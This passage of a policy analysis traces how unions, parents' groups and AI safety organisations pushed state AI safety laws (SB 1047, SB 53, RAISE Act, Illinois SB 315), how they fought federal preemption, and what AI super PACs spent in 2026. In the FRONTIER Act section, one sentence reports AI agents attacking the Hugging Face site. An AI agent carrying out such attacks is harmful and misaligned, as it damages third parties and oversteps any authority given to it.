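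Sanders also announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the declaration calls for a prohibition only until there is scientific consensus and public support. His partner on the bill was Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so this was an alliance within the left. Axios had noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that other critics of the industry regard talk of an AI apocalypse as hype. Bannon told the assembly, "We're not doomers." The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes*.

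Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, was also due to speak. She told Curi in an interview that parents of children harmed by social media would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good Kids Online Safety Act. Such bargains can break up a coalition, and potential partners can see where she stands more clearly from her refusal than from any of the 33 principles. But her statement doesn't bind other parents' groups.

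### What have they done together?

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which launched on the day of the assembly, is the most organised result so far. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. The coalition has its own chief executive and executive director, and plans to work on five subjects: coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, campaign messages, and the market for better AI.

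Its steering committee consists of Project Liberty, the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the research institute Mila, and includes no union, church or parents' group. The coalition could be easier to run than Humans First because its leaders have more in common. But it could also repeat the insularity that the New Orleans meeting tried to overcome, with unions and churches providing signatures while foundations and institutes choose the strategy.

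Since the declaration, other activity has mostly come from individual organisations. The Future of Life Institute set aside up to $8 million for advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, but its charitable status prevents it from supporting candidates. In March, Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. Ekō, a campaigning organisation, invited the public to sign the declaration and said its authors would deliver it to policymakers and executives. Sanders also invited Tegmark to brief senators from both parties in private on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

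These efforts may persuade people, but in none of them did the left, the right, unions and churches write a bill together and lobby for it. The conservative letter comes closest to a shared demand for a particular policy, though conservatives addressed it to a president on their own side. Teachers' unions have won a more concrete commitment from Microsoft, which agreed to protect students' data from use in AI training and to tell educators more about the technology. The unions negotiated directly with Microsoft, whose industry the institute had kept out of New Orleans.

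## How did coalitions get state AI safety laws passed?

Unions, parents' groups and AI safety organisations have had more success with particular state bills. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three laws make the largest AI developers disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill with the same author and most of the same sponsors as SB 53. This suggests that the coalition could get a bill through the legislature, but that Newsom signed SB 53 mainly because it required much less of the companies.

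### The bill Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside organisations can sponsor a bill, which lets them take part in negotiations over its text. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, and Encode, then called Encode Justice. Unions and Hollywood actors supported the bill, as did the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office, also credits women's groups and youth activists.

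Trade associations led the opposition to California's SB 1047. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and asked for a national approach instead. OpenAI also wanted the federal government to handle regulation, and warned in a letter that companies would leave California (Fortune, 2024). Some opponents claimed that developers could go to jail if other people misused their products, which Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* calls misleading. The legislature still passed the bill, by 32 votes to 1 in the Senate and with 48 votes in the 80-member Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

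The table compares its main duties with those of SB 53, which the same committee describes in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, but the full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million |
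| Safety plan | In place before training, with the ability to shut the model down | Published online; the company sets its own standards but must follow them |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Yes | No |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
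| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
| Oversight | A new state board with power to make rules | Existing agencies, which collect reports and advise the legislature |

The first penalty under SB 1047 could have reached 10 million dollars for a model that cost 100 million dollars to train. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company subject to all of the law's duties. However, the state can fine a company under SB 53 for failing to publish a document. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties only after a model had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

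In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. Wiener complained that Newsom thought the bill went both too far and not far enough, and that the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to change the bill.

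Newsom's objection about size doesn't explain why he signed SB 53, because that law keeps the computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold, so its full duties cover fewer developers. His other objections explain his decision better, since SB 53 sets no safety standards of its own and its incident reports should produce some of the evidence he wanted.

### A small bill that grew and then shrank

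SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster for researchers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* records no timely opposition to that version, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025. Amendments in July added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, so the unanimous vote is not evidence that senators wanted to regulate AI developers.

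Amendments in early September then removed much of what industry disliked. They dropped the requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, such as outside experts who test a model. Encode, again a sponsor, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

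The Assembly's privacy committee held a second hearing on 11 September, with two witnesses on each side and two minutes for each witness. The full Assembly passed SB 53 the next day by 45 votes to 7, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 had received three more votes there, although absences could easily explain the difference. There is no sign that SB 53 was more popular with the Assembly.

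The committee's analysis lists 56 supporters, though three are Encode under different names. They include the state's union federation, the Service Employees International Union, ironworkers, parents' groups, privacy advocates, AI safety organisations and the AI company Anthropic. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the amendments. An organisation that needs its board's approval could hardly have responded in a week, so the sponsors in effect decided for much of the coalition. Some listed groups may have been supporting the earlier version of the bill, which included audits.

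OpenAI's position was unclear. CalMatters listed the company as an opponent. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI had dropped its formal opposition but was still lobbying against the bill.

### A report that both sides quoted

After the veto, Newsom set up an expert working group on the most advanced AI models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could not easily dismiss the group as Wiener's allies. In its June 2025 report, the group called for more transparency, incident reporting and stronger protection for whistleblowers, but did not endorse any bill.

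The sponsors of SB 53 matched their bill to the report point by point. To oppose the bill, the chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups quoted the same report's warning about thresholds based on a company's size, since small companies such as China's DeepSeek can also build powerful models.

The working group acted as a policy broker by giving the two sides shared terms to argue in. It also gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a bill from an author whose AI safety bill he had vetoed a year earlier. But the final law uses the kind of size threshold the group's report warned about, and it does not require audits, although the report stressed independent evaluation. The sponsors, their opponents and the governor's office settled those points in the last weeks of the session, so Newsom's staff may have been more important brokers than the working group.

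### Did the first bill have to fail?

According to the summary of the podcast interview by Qureshi, SB 1047 had to fail so that SB 53 could succeed. Revanur herself was more cautious, saying one could argue that her side needed SB 1047 to get SB 53 passed in the way it was. The SB 1047 campaign had built ties with unions and Wiener's office, made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating advanced AI, and caught the governor's attention.

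All these benefits came from campaigning for SB 1047, and a narrower bill might have brought some of them too. Only the working group clearly came from the veto. The veto was useful, but there is no evidence that it was necessary. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have had a stronger law a year earlier, and nobody would have needed SB 53. If his office had asked Wiener for a weaker bill in the summer of 2024, they might have reached much the same compromise then.

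Revanur also conceded that SB 1047 may have made matters worse by being too aggressive too soon. She thought even the word "liability" provoked opposition, though the bill stopped well short of making companies pay for all harm regardless of fault. By 2025, new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, had also made policymakers in Sacramento more anxious about AI.

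### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the act. It gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought much of the text closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the 72-hour deadline and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In both states, the maximum fine for a first violation fell by 90% before the governor signed.

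Illinois went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in late May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its deadline and fines match New York's, but Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI systems, according to an NBC 5 Chicago report that Encode reprinted. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, who has an interest in saying so, called it the strongest AI safety law in the country.

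Revanur argues that each state's law makes the next one easier to pass, because legislators elsewhere can see that a bill survived the lobbying and governors can see another governor getting credit for signing one. The order of events only partly supports this. California can't have helped the RAISE Act through New York's legislature, because SB 53 hadn't passed yet. SB 53 may have made Hochul more willing to sign, but it also gave her a weaker model to move toward, and so seems to have lowered the standard in New York. In Illinois, it served as a minimum to build on.

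Illinois is her best evidence, because its law restored the audits that California had dropped. But by May 2026 legislators had other reasons to act, including alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. Also, all three states passed their bills. A better test would include states where similar bills failed, and measure whether such failures became rarer after California acted.

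### Encode's change of method

Encode began in 2020 as a network of unpaid school and university students. They could get many people to phone a member of Congress, but Revanur found it hard to turn that support into political results. She was also uneasy about claiming to speak for the public, because people's views on AI vary and are often half-formed. Encode now brings together groups that already have a stake in AI, such as child-safety organisations and mothers whose children died after using chatbots, and lets them speak for themselves.

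This spares Encode the work of building a mass membership, but its partners sometimes want things that cross its internal "bright lines". When a partner asks for help with a child-safety bill, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks how the bill would affect free speech. Revanur says trust also helps, because partners who know Encode will phone to ask about a clause before objecting to it.

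Outsiders can't easily check an organisation's internal limits on compromise, but SB 53 shows roughly where some of them were. Revanur described outside audits as very central to the original bill, yet Encode accepted their removal. It fought harder to make the law cover models that companies use internally before release or never release, and it won. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, though a late amendment kept the summaries from the public.

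In late summer 2025, at a critical stage in the SB 53 negotiations, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. The subpoena was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, in which Encode had filed a brief raising concerns about the conversion. OpenAI called it routine litigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said publicly that the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side.

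OpenAI had a legitimate question about Musk, who owned a competitor and had supported SB 1047. But whatever OpenAI intended, its subpoena put Encode, a small organisation, under strain. Encode feared that its private conversations with legislators about SB 53 would leak, and it had to take precautions at a particularly bad time. Revanur said companies usually serve subpoenas at an organisation's address, and OpenAI had also done that.

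Calvin's account of it drew six million views. In a conciliatory statement, Revanur called such tactics well below the standard OpenAI should hold itself to, but said it was reasonable for the company to worry about collusion. Qureshi thought she seemed intimidated. Revanur replied that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists in every state capital and needed to be able to work with them. She says the relationship has since improved.

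### Why did the second bill succeed?

Both bills had a broad coalition behind them, Wiener was the author of both, and two of the three sponsors were the same. These factors can't explain why Newsom vetoed the first bill and signed the second. Wiener's persistence explains only why there was a second bill.

Supporting these laws can hurt legislators politically. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC network, spent 8 million dollars against him. Other super PACs spent more than 18 million on ads supporting him, according to a Politico report reprinted by Encode. He narrowly lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the result was hardly a rejection of the law.

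Public opinion doesn't explain the difference well either. Wiener's office said polls had repeatedly shown overwhelming support for SB 1047 in both parties, and Newsom vetoed it anyway. Revanur herself thinks few people yet choose a candidate because of AI. Growing public concern could still have made a second veto more awkward, but the polls can't show whether it did.

Company support did change when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and the endorsement may have reassured Newsom. But it came after the amendments, so it was partly a result of the bill's weaker content. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

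The content of the legislation changed the most, and in the direction opponents wanted. New York's fines also changed in that direction. This explanation fits a method Revanur describes, in which advocates turn something a few companies already do voluntarily into a legal duty for all of them. The working group's report mattered too, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the content because the report gave Newsom public reasons to prefer a law based on disclosure. Weak duties aren't always necessary, since Illinois's law requires audits and still won the support of two leading AI companies.

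### Compromise or capture?

The argument that company support for SB 53 amounts to regulatory capture starts with how little the law requires. Transformer pointed out that most of the companies already published the safety policies and reports it requires, though inconsistently. Anthropic said the same in its endorsement. A company that backs such a law gets credit for accepting regulation without having to change much, and can cite the law when someone proposes a stronger one. Qureshi raised a related worry with Revanur, that a weak law in California could set a low bar for other states and Congress.

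Anthropic replied in its letter that competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes, and that a common legal duty would prevent this. But the law lets a company weaken its safety plan at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Having to publish the change may embarrass the company.

SB 53 is also a poor fit for the bootleggers and Baptists story, at least in its simplest form. The law exempts most small competitors from its main duties, which it would not do if large companies had written it to crush those competitors. Anthropic gains in a different way, because its large rivals now have to publish what it already publishes.

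OpenAI's change of position is better evidence of real compromise. It opposed audits when California was considering SB 53, then supported an Illinois bill that required them. Revanur attributes the change partly to outside pressure and partly to OpenAI employees who had begun to notice the company's lobbying. She also thinks its leaders saw that fighting every bill wasn't working. But the company's support for the Illinois bill didn't mean its leaders had stopped opposing the people who write such laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to the super PAC network that campaigned against Bores.

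One test for capture is whether a company supports any rule that would burden it. Audits could be a burden if an independent auditor judges the company by an outside standard, but they will be only a small one if the company chooses an auditor who just checks that it followed its own plan.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed further AI legislation in California. SB 813 began as a plan for independent private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 as a plan for a state register of AI auditors. Both concern the kind of outside checking that SB 53's sponsors had given up. A register would show the public who the auditors are, but an auditor who needs a company's next contract has a conflict of interest, as does a facilitator paid by only one partner.

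## How has the coalition against federal preemption fared?

State laws on advanced AI would lose much of their force if Congress overrode them, so preemption has been the main federal fight for the unions, child-safety groups, civil-rights organisations and AI safety advocates who work together on AI. They have done well at blocking it, since Congress took it up several times between July 2025 and December 2026 and never passed it. They have been less successful at protecting individual states from pressure by the Trump administration. They began to disagree once two members of Congress offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption.

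### From the budget bill to the defence bill

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which a House committee put into a budget bill in May 2025. Laws that apply to everybody, such as those against fraud, would have survived. But the moratorium would have replaced the rest with essentially nothing (Bullock, *Congress Should Do Something*, 2026), so its opponents had no trade-off to argue about. Civil-rights and consumer groups objected in a letter that states had begun to protect people from AI in hiring, housing, health care, policing and finance (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025).

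On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. By November, Republicans were circulating new language to stop states enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes and few members would vote against over one clause. That attempt failed in December, according to Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026).

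Supporters of preemption have a coalition too. In January 2026, Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform joined the Abundance Institute and other free-market groups in signing Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which called for temporary preemption while Congress worked on a lasting national law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes.

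### Going around Congress

President Trump also tried to weaken state laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting state laws. The commission gave Colorado's AI Act as an example.

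The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed all three, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Its director, Alan Butler, argued that neither a president nor an agency can abolish state laws on their own. EPIC complained that the framework did little to protect people.

Butler may well be right about the law, but a state can give way before any court rules. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state senate's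 majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, though the timing doesn't prove that the letter was the cause. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so Republican voters evidently didn't hold the bill against him.

Connecticut did not give way. Its governor signed a broad AI law even though CCIA had asked him to veto it.

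### Federal safety rules, at a price

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan had favoured stricter oversight. She wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back the draft. Their joint article in Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented the draft as a way to protect Americans and support innovation under one set of rules.

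The draft would have made the most advanced developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to checks by independent bodies. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that would have become the regulator for these rules. In return, it would have barred states for three years from applying any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

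The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the clause in court against laws it wasn't meant to cover. The public employees' union AFSCME, the American Federation of Teachers and the AI Now Institute signed a letter, which Check My Ads published, asking for a federal floor that states could build on. The White House, by contrast, was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

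The most prominent safety group to refuse was Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Its president, Brad Carson, said that the draft turned the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. He argued that the states had been a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, as MacKenzie reports in *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. ARI's partners in a petition campaign in Trahan's home state included Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and local chapters of Indivisible, a progressive network.

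### Did safety groups turn down a good offer?

Anton Leicht argues in *The Flood* that the draft contained unmistakable safety gains, so a safety coalition might have been expected to find the choice difficult. Instead, prominent groups forcefully rejected the draft, and ARI ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored its safety provisions. According to Leicht, the advertisements linked preemption to civil-rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

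Leicht attributes this to two tactical decisions. The groups believed that growing public concern would bring a better deal later, so they wanted to defeat an early one. They had also committed themselves to the very broad alliance that beat the 2025 moratorium, and he thinks most of its members would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. This resembles the invented bargaining example, in which a safety group gives up audits because it expects to need its partners again. Leicht thinks the main harm comes later, because a legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with unions or privacy groups may now expect attack advertisements for proposing a compromise.

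Leicht concedes that neither decision was unreasonable and that the draft was probably never going to pass. This weakens his complaint about June, because the groups gave up little by rejecting a bill that would probably have failed anyway, but it doesn't weaken his worry about future legislators.

The dates support part of his account. ARI announced its advertisements on a Monday, as MacKenzie describes in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, and the sponsors released the draft that Thursday. ARI therefore opposed preemption before it could have read the published draft. But Trahan had already announced a bill that would override many state laws, and the best time to influence a draft is before its release.

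Some safety advocates also had reasons other than loyalty to allies for rejecting the draft. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but judged it harmful overall as written because its preemption was too broad.

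### What the text can settle

Some of these claims concern the draft's wording, and others are predictions about politics.

| Claim | Made by | How it compares with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The safety gains were real | Leicht | Mostly right, though it was unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate |
| It would block state laws on models before deployment | ARI | Right for three years, except for laws that apply generally |
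| It would freeze laws protecting children, workers and consumers | ARI | Possible for some laws, depending on how courts read "specifically regulating" |
| Almost any rule on AI's behaviour could count as a rule on development | Demand Progress | Too strong, because the draft exempted "post-deployment activities", but the exemption was vague |
| The campaign scared off sympathetic legislators | Leicht | The text can't show this |

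Leicht's first claim holds up well when the federal draft is compared with Illinois's law, the strictest state law. Bullock points out that companies in Illinois will choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to cause the least trouble, and that the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. The federal draft would have had a regulator license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. The regulator could also have set minimum standards for safety plans, whereas in California xAI can comply with a short plan written in general terms.

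The claim about children is harder to judge. A state law that fines a company when its chatbot encourages a child to self-harm would probably survive, because it concerns a product already in use. A law that requires the company to test for this before release looks like a rule about development, which the draft defined to include evaluating a model before deployment. Demand Progress adds that companies do most of their safety work during training, so they could argue that a rule about a model's behaviour is really a rule about how they build it.

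Bullock found no existing preemption law that uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so there is no precedent for how courts would read it. He thought a judge would probably not accept the narrowest reading, in which the draft replaced only the three state laws on catastrophic risk. He expected that if that reading were certain, most of the safety community and some of the draft's other opponents, including child-safety advocates, would support the draft or stay neutral. ARI's warning was therefore plausible, but voters can't learn how uncertain it was from an advertisement that mentions only dead children.

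### The bill that came back

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers only in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would preserve laws that protect minors and laws on how people use AI. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

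Several critics softened toward the bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, now backed the bill, according to *ICYMI* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called it a step in the right direction but said some important issues still had to be settled. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative-leaning group that works on AI and children, called it "a serious step forward". Leicht, who also liked the bill, had doubted that the allies would accept such a trade, but narrower preemption made the trade acceptable to at least one group focused on children.

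These last three comments come from *What They're Saying*, a selection of praise published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The office described its sources as a broad coalition, but none of the nine organisations it quoted was a union or civil-rights group, and ARI was not among them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes but set out its remaining objections in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the market of federal auditors would take years to develop, and that the preemption had no end date, whereas the draft's would have ended after three years. It also objected that companies would decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. Trahan's summary is consistent with these objections. It mentions no delay or expiry,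 and it defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. However, an outside body would assess the precautions of the largest developers, and the government could intervene.

It is hard to say who deserves credit for the narrower bill. ARI and its partners applied public pressure while Public Knowledge offered detailed criticism, and the sponsors prefer to credit the criticism. News of AI agents attacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face may also have made the sponsors more willing to add safety powers. Still, the hostile campaign didn't prevent a better offer. The bill then stalled. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July.

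### The money in the midterms

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on opposite sides of the same dispute over AI in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules. Its backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million. Public First supported candidates who favoured stricter regulation, with money from Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety. Carson, the president of ARI, also co-founded Public First.

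Their most expensive direct contest was the Manhattan primary that Alex Bores lost in June. Public First spent 15 million dollars supporting him and Leading the Future spent 8 million opposing him, according to a Bloomberg report on the results carried by NDTV Profit. The figure of 18 million covers all the super PACs on his side, and Leicht's figure of 19 million is presumably another version of that total. Because Bores had more than twice as much outside money behind him as Leading the Future spent against him, his defeat is weak evidence that the industry can buy a result.

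Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars to win this race, and may have lost donations as a result. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman dropped a plan to donate another 25 million dollars. In October the investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Leicht thinks such races can hurt the safety side too, because candidates learn from them to avoid the subject of AI, and opponents can easily raise money against a small, visible group of safety funders.

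Over the whole campaign, Public First spent more than 63 million dollars by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least 54 million. The higher figures for Leading the Future are the 140 million dollars in commitments it announced, some of which it never received, and the 75 million it had earlier reported raising.

The journalist Molly White's total is harder to reconcile with the two networks' figures, which add up to 117 million dollars. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at 250 million dollars, 170 million of it by crypto groups, which leaves about 80 million for AI. White may have counted only super PACs' spending on races for Congress, while the networks' figures may include other races or affiliated groups. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than 2 million dollars on the Florida governor's race.

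### Forty-one winners out of 48

Bloomberg counted 41 winners (85 per cent) among the 48 candidates for Congress whom Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won (59 per cent). Leading the Future's rate is higher partly because it supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help.

Suppose, for example, that 37 of Leading the Future's candidates and 6 of Public First's had no serious opponent, and all of them won. Each group would then have won 4 of its 11 competitive races. The real division is unknown, but these invented numbers fit both groups' totals, so we can't tell from the overall win rates which group was better at winning competitive races.

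White separated safe races from competitive ones in the record of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. She found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her *Election results* page (White) counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or say it only leans to one side. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing causes. Spending on safe seats can still be worthwhile, because it rewards friendly members and builds a record that frightens others, as long as nobody checks which races it includes.

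Leading the Future's 41 winners include only candidates it backed, so the count leaves out its best-known success, the defeat of Bores. Winning candidates also may not support the policies the group wants. Byron Donalds, whom it helped elect governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

### Did the coalition resist the lobbying?

The November results did not help the campaign for preemption. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's original one. Public First supported both, and it also helped Representative Valerie Foushee win a close primary. Foushee co-chairs the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft.

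But when a party gains this many seats, some of its candidates win regardless of their views on AI. Voters also had their own reasons to distrust the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't distinguish people who fear losing control of AI from people who are angry about a power bill. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which suggests that local opposition was strong enough to sway votes without help from Washington safety groups.

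On the available figures, the pro-regulation network outspent its opponents, so the election is also a poor example of ordinary citizens defeating a richer opponent. Part of the network's money came from Anthropic, an AI company that will have to obey the rules. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, and it has supported laws that require outside audits. But it competes with OpenAI, whose president helped fund the other side, and it can withdraw its money if it comes to dislike a bill. To the extent that the coalition relies on Anthropic, it is resisting only part of the industry.

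Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, the industry's money is less of a threat to them than it was. But it still buys access, which may be enough for a group that only wants to stop or weaken a bill.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. This is roughly what the unions and the AI Now Institute had asked for in the summer, and it suggests that the coalition was right to expect better terms. But Trahan had not released the text by the end of November. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without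 him. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, so a floor would take away much of what he got from the deal.

A federal floor also leaves open who decides whether a state law is more protective. If federal law gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, a state deadline of 24 hours would clearly be stricter. It is less clear whether a state law with a shorter deadline but a much smaller fine would be more protective.

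*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a public debate in Washington on 1 December where some of these disagreements came up. Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Matt Schruers of CCIA said the industry's real aim was a consistent national approach, which a federal floor may not provide. Fiefia wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and Washington to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill divides responsibility in a similar way, although Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah, which covers some of the same catastrophic risks.

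For now the states can keep legislating, but the coalition has not won a federal safety law. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. The 60-vote rule also protects state laws, unless preemption is put in a budget bill that needs only a simple majority, as the 2025 moratorium was.

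## What makes a reform last once it has passed?

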